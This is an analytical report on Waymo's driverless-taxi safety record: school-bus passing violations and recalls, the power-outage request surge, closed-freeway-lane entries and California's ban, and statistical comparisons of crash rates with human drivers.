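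Most of the cases known outside Waymo were found by reviewing video. The school district in Austin, Texas, had received no reports from its bus drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025). The district reviewed its stop-arm camera footage only after hearing about Atlanta. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district without cameras might have had similar violations without knowing it.

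On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that they had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software. But that can't explain the later violations, which brought the district's count to 24 by mid-January.

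Other evidence suggests that the August update was not the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. According to FOX 7 Austin, the district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, about a month before most cars received the update. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop at all, whereas the fault in the recall affected cars that had stopped or were stopping.

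The district asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have protected students during those hours whatever was causing the cars' failures, but Waymo would have lost much of the day's business. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

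Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often before it decided on the recall. In Austin, drivers of all kinds do it a little over 7,000 times a year, or about 3,500 times in half a school year. Waymo's 24 illegal passes are 0.7 percent of that half-year total. Waymo's cars were therefore worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.7 percent of the traffic that met these buses, but nobody outside the company can say what their share was.

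### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker replied "No". The car then drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

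The November remedy could not prevent this because it prioritizes staying still if the bus has active signals, and here the car acted on an answer that the bus had none. The planner now depended on a person several states away for that answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistance workers answer specific requests, and the software can use or reject their advice. The workers do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it asked gave similar assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

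The doubt is justified. A car needs evidence of its own to reject an answer, but it asks for help when that evidence is weak, so the option to reject advice gives the least protection in the cases where the car asks. The calculation used for the fog alarms also gives the chance that the signals are active after a "No". Suppose workers are wrong 2 percent of the time. If the software put the chance at 50 percent before asking, a "No" lowers it to 2 percent. If the software put it at 90 percent, a "No" lowers it only to 16 percent. A car that treats a "No" as permission to drive in both cases ignores what its own sensors have detected. Waiting usually means only a short delay while the bus finishes loading, whereas passing it could kill a child. A second worker's "No" would reduce the 16 percent to about 0.4 percent, but only if the two workers' mistakes were independent, which they would not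 be if both saw the same unclear picture.

The reason the worker answered "No" is still unknown. Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated information. An ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed. A still image taken between flashes could show the bus with no lights on, though the stop arms should have been visible.

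The NTSB is also examining a case from 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), has added another from 25 March. It does not appear to have published a probable cause or safety recommendations yet.

### Many cars asking for help at once

Remote assistance also assumes that a worker is free to answer. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This ratio can work well if cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. That assumption failed during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

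The power cut affected almost a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small. During the power cut, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent a surge of requests.

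Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and cars waiting for answers stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though ordinary congestion caused some of them. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars.

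An average load hides surges in requests. Spread over eleven hours, 7,000 junctions are only about 11 a minute. Suppose 20 workers each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. The delays can then lead to more requests, because a stationary car blocks others that may also ask for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other.

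Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a traffic lane for advice counts as Level 4. At that level the system should reach a safe state without human help, and stopping in the middle of a junction is arguably not safe. City officials showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the waiting cars, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge also delayed answers on its phone line for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

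Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it means the cars must handle more dark junctions correctly without a human check. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that they can, although remote workers had confirmed an unknown number of them.

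A power cut that also disabled the mobile network would be harder to handle, because no request would get through. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a critic of the RSS formula, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

### What would show that the fault is gone

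On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to check whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. It had found "a large number" of reported incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

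The cars may have improved even though most of the incidents came after the fix. Suppose NHTSA had counted 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen by more than three quarters. The real totals are not public, because NHTSA's filing marks them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Still, a complete remedy would have left no incidents, so either the fix failed in some cases or the cars had other faults.

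Early judgements about whether violations have fallen are unreliable in both directions because the counts are small. Austin counted another five violations between 20 November and mid-January, about five school weeks after allowing for holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, we would expect 7.5 violations in that time. But if violations occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing five or fewer without any improvement is about one in four.

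Waymo's months without a citation are stronger evidence. If violations happen at a rate of λ a week, the chance of none in *n* weeks is exp(−λ*n*), which falls to 5 percent when λ = 3/*n*. There were roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November, so no violations in Austin during that time would suggest a rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate.

This calculation counts citations as if they were violations. That works if the same share of violations leads to a citation as before, but it would mislead if a district had switched off its cameras or stopped issuing tickets. The calculation also assumes that the cars still encounter as many school buses. If Waymo had started routing them around bus stops, the citations would disappear while the fault remained. Waymo's software has presumably changed several times since March, so the record covers several versions. Another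 update could bring back the fault, which an August 2025 update introduced.

In early December 2025, Waymo and the Austin district also ran a direct test, using two Waymo cars and seven district school buses in a parking lot for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. Even if each car had met a bus every minute, there would have been only 480 encounters, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters would have a 62 percent chance of not appearing. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that might make the software register a blocked city bus. The session was probably more useful for perception, since Waymo described it as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

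Engineers could learn more by counting the situations that used to trigger the fault than by waiting for violations. Suppose the software detects 200 times that it is blocking a priority vehicle while a school bus has its arm out, and the car stays still every time. The new ranking very probably works in at least 98.5 percent of such cases. If the software never detects this situation, the absence of violations does not test the ranking. Waymo could run the same check in simulation on recorded stops before each release, including stops where a remote worker gives a wrong answer.

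In December 2025, NHTSA requested much of the necessary data in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and when the car had requested remote help. It also asked for video showing the car's planned path alongside its predictions for other road users. With this data, investigators could calculate a violation rate for each version and separate incidents caused by faulty predictions from those caused by a missed signal or a wrong answer from remote help.

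## Waymo and closed freeway lanes: restricting where the cars may drive

Waymo responded to the school-bus fault with new software. A developer can also narrow the operational design domain, keeping its cars away from the places or weather in which the software fails. Waymo did this several times in 2026, after its driverless taxis drove into closed freeway lanes and onto a flooded road. A restriction can take effect within a day, whereas new software may take weeks. But in November, three taxis drove into closed lanes three days after Waymo narrowed the domain to make this less likely. Two days later, California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways.

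California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the domain, so the domain's limits in that state are legal as well as technical. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* states that the DMV approved an expanded domain on 21 November 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix that month and added Miami and Austin in 2026.

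### Twenty-four entries in seven months

Waymo described the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers its recall of the 3,871 cars that could then use freeways without a driver. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the autumn events led to another recall, 26E086, of all 4,488 driverless cars.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway sections | Waymo's response |
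|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Limited freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Paused freeway rides; installed new software from 16 June; began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the domain on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, ending all freeway rides |

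The Phoenix work zones were planned in advance, and the cars drove past ramp closure signs. In May the cars entered through gaps between the cones that marked off the next lane. One passenger, Elliot Slade, saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car then sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

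Waymo designed the June software to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The National Academies committee recommends slowing down in this way when perception is uncertain. Waymo also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had already entered a zone.

Cones, patrol cars or work vehicles had closed the lanes in the eight cases before the November restriction, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 5 November, three cars entered a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that on 6 November a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly on the shoulder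 before the police blocked its way.

None of the 11 autumn entries caused a collision or an injury. But many of the year's entries came in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one car misreads a row of cones, every car that follows may misread it too, whereas the next human driver may read it correctly. The number of closures the software mishandled is therefore more informative than the number of cars that entered them.

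### Two causes that are hard to separate

Waymo said its cars entered closed freeway lanes in May because the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A simplified planner shows how these causes can combine.

Suppose the planner gives each option a cost and chooses the cheapest. Staying behind a stalled vehicle costs 30, because traffic may hit the car from behind. Driving into a closed lane costs 100, but the software puts the chance that the lane is closed at only 20 percent, so the expected cost is 20 and the car changes lanes. Engineers can correct this in two ways:

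- *Better recognition.* If the software puts the chance at 80 percent, the expected cost rises to 80 and the car stays where it is.
- *A higher penalty.* If driving into a closed lane costs 200, the expected cost is 40 and the car stays even with poor recognition.

The higher penalty can also make the car too cautious. When a stray cone beside an open lane makes the software 20 percent sure that the lane is closed, the car will now stay behind the stalled vehicle even though it could safely go around. Waiting there on a freeway can also cause a crash. Engineers have to account for the recognition component's errors when they set the penalty, and an update to either the component or the penalty can leave the two mismatched, much as new predictions did with the school buses.

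Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, suspects that a deeper cause is Waymo's move to end-to-end learning. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he thinks Waymo has struggled since then with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones. This is plausible, because a network that learns from examples may have been trained on few gaps that it must not use. But Waymo says its software has a separate layer that checks each proposed path, and its recall report does not attribute the problem to the change of design.

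### A flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo had already used a restriction as a remedy in the spring. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but drove on. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,791 cars.

On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving in conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes while it worked on a permanent remedy. The car in San Antonio had detected the hazard but lacked a rule that made it stop, so better flood detection alone would not have been enough.

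In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. The April restriction covered only faster roads, and the cars may have met the water on slower streets. If so, Waymo enforced the restriction correctly but made it too narrow.

### Conditions known in advance and on arrival

A restriction works best when a car can check before a trip whether a condition holds. Some of the conditions in these recalls are much easier to check in advance than others.

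| Condition | When a car can know it | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| The route uses a freeway | Before the trip | The map |
| Heavy rain is likely | Before the trip, with some error | A weather forecast |
| A ramp will close for planned work | Before the trip, if someone has announced it | Road authorities |
| Water covers the road | On arrival | The car's sensors, or a report from another vehicle |
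| Cones close a lane | On arrival, unless someone has announced the work | The car's sensors |
| Police are holding back traffic | On arrival | The car's sensors |
| An officer signals the car to stop | On arrival, while the officer is visible | The car's sensors |

A developer who wants to avoid a condition in the lower half of the table can restrict something in the upper half that tends to accompany it. Waymo used forecasts and maps to avoid water, and in November it stopped driving on freeways to avoid closed lanes there. Such a restriction never matches the condition exactly, so it rules out some safe trips, allows some dangerous ones, or both.

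Suppose a road floods on five days a year. Closing it to driverless cars whenever the forecast exceeds 25 mm of rain removes 30 days of service, including four of the five flood days. The company loses 26 days on which the road doesn't flood, and its cars are still exposed to one flood. A 10 mm limit might avoid all five floods but lose 75 days without one. The most cautious choice of this kind is to give up freeways altogether, which prevents every entry into a closed freeway lane but also rules out every ordinary freeway ride.

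Keeping the cars off freeways does not address closed lanes elsewhere. Freeways are a rough proxy for high speed, which is a good reason for more caution. A car at 65 mph has about 2.6 times the kinetic energy of one at 40 mph and less time to interpret a confusing scene. But road crews also close lanes on 40 mph roads, where Waymo's taxis still drive.

### Announcements, maps and boundaries

A less drastic restriction would let the cars use freeways except where lanes are closed. This would preserve most of the service, but it would depend on several assumptions that a complete freeway ban does not need.

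Restricting where the cars drive assumes that someone announces each closure. Road authorities can publish planned work, but a crash or a fallen load closes a lane without notice. Suppose the fleet encounters 1,000 closed lanes a week and enters 10 of them, six among the 900 announced closures and four among the 100 unannounced ones. If the cars avoid every announced closure, they encounter 90 percent fewer closed lanes, but entries fall by only 60 percent because the cars are more likely to enter the unannounced closures that remain.

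The Interstate 280 case involved a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold drivers back. Police do this to clear debris or to slow traffic before it reaches a crash. There may be no cones or signs, so drivers have to work out from the patrol car's movements that nobody may pass. People working further ahead may believe the road is empty, so a car that gets past endangers them even if it avoids every vehicle it meets.

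*The map is current.* Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that sudden changes to a road can make a map made in advance differ from what the car's sensors detect. If a car downloads closures every 15 minutes, it can travel 16 miles at 65 mph before a new closure reaches it. A crew may also start 20 minutes early or move the cones during the night. The developer can add a margin by keeping its cars off the road for an hour before and after the scheduled work, but it will lose more trips.

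*The car can detect when it reaches the boundary.* If the domain excludes all freeways, the boundary is at the on-ramp, and the car can plan a route that never reaches it. But if it excludes only closed lanes, the car has to recognise the cones that mark the boundary, which is the task it failed at. A runtime monitor would help only if it recognised closures in some other way, such as by receiving a signal from the road crew's equipment.

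A car that detects the boundary still needs somewhere safe to go. Before a trip, it can choose another route, but on a freeway it may have to merge or stop with fast traffic behind it, as a Tesla Cybercab would in thickening fog. At freeway speeds, it also travels farther while waiting for help from a remote worker. If an answer takes ten seconds, the car covers about 290 metres at 65 mph, compared with 110 metres at 25 mph.

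### What the three November entries show

The entries on 9 November are strong evidence that the restriction of 6 November left gaps, but weak evidence about how many entries it prevented. If the three cars at Burlingame count as one event, at most six events occurred in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November. Assuming that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one more in the next three days would be almost 40 percent without any restriction, and about 22 percent if the restriction had halved the rate.

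Waymo could have learned more by checking whether the restricted area included the closures of 9 November. If it did, the controls had failed to keep the cars out. If it did not, Waymo had drawn the boundary in the wrong place or had never received notice of the work. These failures need different repairs, and Waymo could not tell them apart by counting entries into the closures.

Months earlier, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman had criticised the company's quick fixes, asking how it checks that they work and why it did not treat them as recalls from the start. The objection is strong in the freeway case, because cars entered closed lanes again after the changes of April, June and early November. Restricting cars on the day a fault appears, before anyone understands the cause, is still reasonable. Deciding when to lift the restriction is harder. Waymo lifted it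 in April after improving how its cars dealt with freeway closures, but in May cars drove between cones.

### An officer hidden by traffic

On 19 November, along with the recall for closed lanes, Waymo filed recall 26E087, which concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026, the only collision that Waymo has linked to the fault. A Waymo car stopped when a police officer signalled it to, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

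The software had correctly interpreted the gesture but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. In effect, it assumed that an instruction applies only while the car can see the person who gave it. Uber's car in Tempe had a similar weakness, since it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label.

Remembering the instruction solves this problem, but the car then has to decide when the instruction has ended. An officer may wave the car on while a truck blocks its view, or leave once the traffic lights work again. A car that keeps following the old instruction could block the junction. A cautious design might have the car wait for a new gesture and, if none comes, ask a remote worker, who would see only what the cameras show.

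Waymo could not easily have avoided this condition by restricting where its cars drive, because police direct traffic not only at some planned events but also at any junction after a crash or a power cut. Excluding every place where this might happen would have ended the service. Waymo instead sent out new software, starting in mid-September and finishing on 6 November, six months after the crash. AutoSpies reports that the recall came only after the update, partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how self-driving cars should respond to people directing traffic.

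### What California wants to see

The DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after cars entered such zones in May. The November restriction covers only California, but Waymo also stopped its commercial freeway rides in every other market.

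Waymo told Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, that the incidents were "largely isolated". It called the two November recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Whether the incidents were isolated depends partly on how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly. If they passed 100,000, 24 entries would be a low rate, though workers in the closed lanes might still find it too high. If they passed 2,000, the cars would have entered more than one in a hundred.

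To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will then review the corrections. A better list of planned closures would probably not satisfy the DMV, because the evidence has to show how the cars handle conditions when they encounter them. NHTSA took a similar view of the flood recall. In its reply to Waymo, it accepted the weather and map limits as an interim measure but marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

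The DMV's published conditions do not set a maximum rate at which cars may enter closed lanes. To have 95 percent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. At one closure per 100 freeway miles, that is 300,000 miles of testing. The encounters would also have to be varied, because 3,000 passes through the same ten work zones would provide little evidence about others.

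Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over as the car approaches a row of cones, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done, and count it as a failure if it would have entered the closed lane. Some of the testing may be outside California, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, so tests in other states might include very few. Waymo could stage some with the highway patrol, but drivers who know they are in a test may behave more predictably than ordinary drivers.

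As of early December 2026, the California ban still appears to be in force. All 4,488 cars have had the interim freeway restriction since 11 November, and Waymo is still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes.

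## Waymo's crash record: what millions of miles can show

Waymo published crash rates far below those of human drivers during the same months that its taxis passed school buses and entered closed lanes. The strength of this evidence depends on how many miles the cars have driven, which human drivers they are compared with, and whether they will keep driving as they have so far.

### 275 million miles without a death

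In 2016 two researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile brings a death with probability *F*, independently of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent for a car that is as dangerous as a human driver. Solving for *n* gives

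n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F

With *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the requirement is 275 million miles. One death during that driving raises it to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 578 million.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers can take many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car whose true death rate is 20 percent lower would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. Larger differences take fewer miles to detect. A car with an 80 percent lower death rate would have an 87 percent chance of having at most two deaths in 578 million miles.

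A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire, and could cover that distance in about 16 months. But the fleet is that large because it already carries paying passengers, so the public is exposed to the risk before the evidence is available.

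By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

The required distance also depends on the benchmark. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted human drivers in fatal crashes in the areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. Their figures give a rate of 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles, which is as high as it is partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. Against that rate, Waymo would need 136 million miles with no fatal crash, or 286 million with two.

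### Building a human benchmark

Waymo therefore compares more common outcomes, such as crashes with any injury. Its own crashes come from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has been in force since 2021. The human figures come from police records, which Waymo's researchers adjust in four ways:

1. *They count vehicles, not crashes.* When a Waymo car and a human driver collide, the fleet has one crashed vehicle. When two human drivers collide, the human population has two. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make Waymo look much worse than it is.
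2. *They match the vehicles and roads.* The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways.
3. *They match the neighbourhoods.* Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, so the researchers weight each area by how much Waymo drives there.
4. *They correct for missing reports.* NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human injury rate by 47 percent.

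The last correction is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not apply it to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, for which it has no suitable estimate. Any under-reporting of those crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are.

### Waymo's results

Waymo's researchers published the newest peer-reviewed comparison found here in 2025.

 

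*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer crashes with an injury than the human benchmark (95 percent interval 87 to 99). Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

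The figures to June 2026 cover almost five times as many miles, in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). The second column of figures gives the number of crashes expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The ranges are 95 percent Poisson intervals, calculated from the counts as if the human rate were known exactly.

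| Crashes | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction, % (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 (85–99) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 (79–85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 (77–85) |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96 (94–98) |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48 (36–58) |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93 (84–97) |
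| Injury, cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | 86 (74–94) |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Rear-end collisions improved least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. We would expect this if other drivers cause most of them, because better software can stop a car from hitting the one in front but has less influence on the driver behind.

### Independent counts

The IIHS study supports that explanation. Teoh and colleagues analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle at 0.09 times the human rate (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.37). Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars at 0.60 times the human rate (0.35 to 1.03).

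To account for under-reporting, Teoh and colleagues filtered the companies' crashes instead of raising the human figures. They read the crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes, including doubtful cases. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40).

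This method depends on judgement, but the result holds even if the researchers wrongly excluded many crashes. Across all the companies, 16 percent of the crashes they judged too minor to report had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded driverless crashes should have been counted, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44 percent below the human one.

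The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for missing reports explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where it drives. That weighting is reasonable, but much of Waymo's 90 percent reduction in San Francisco depends on it. In a comparison deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, its latest overall injury rate of 0.67 is still 55 percent lower than IIHS's uncorrected human rate of 1.49, although the years and definitions differ.

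Comparisons based on insurance claims don't depend on police records. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). So the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

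These results apply only to Waymo. An earlier San Francisco comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), found that driverless cars from Cruise, a competitor that has since stopped operating them, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Most companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

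Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided this by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. Among all companies' driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share than they do for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the ratio is 1. The mix of crashes doesn't measure how often a company's cars crash, but it is consistent with the pattern in Waymo's rates.

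### Empty cars, slow streets and drunk drivers

Comparable exposure means the two groups drove in similar conditions and had similar numbers of people at risk. Waymo's cars often drive empty, as did about half of those in the crashes IIHS counted. Of the empty cars' crashes, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars.

Jang estimated the effect of occupancy on crash severity across all companies. An injury occurred in 28 percent of the more severe driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44 percent, so occupancy accounts for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result. The injury figures still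 include some benefit from having fewer people in the car, which is real but doesn't come from better driving.

Speed limits are harder to match. In the IIHS study, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Crashes tend to be more severe on faster roads, so this difference could favour Waymo. Time of day may put Waymo at a disadvantage, because 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human crashes, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note that human crash risk is higher at night, especially at weekends. Waymo's published benchmark does not adjust for time of day.

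The average human driver is also a debatable standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare self-driving cars with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive. Fitzgerald (2026) argues in Streetsblog that human driving is too low a standard and that spending on public transport would save more lives, citing Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, who reports that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. This argument is about where to spend money, and it doesn't weaken the finding that a Waymo taxi crashes less often than the cars around it.

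### Many releases in one average

The required-miles calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, states this assumption in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), an email discussion among safety engineers. Waymo changes its software often, but it pools the miles from every release because splitting them would make the results less certain.

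The pooled average mostly describes recent driving, since 79 percent of the miles came after January 2025. It has also been steady. The totals for March and June 2026 imply that Waymo had about 80 to 85 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over those three months, which is close to the overall figure. This is fairly good evidence that Waymo's releases have usually been safe, and some evidence that the next one will be.
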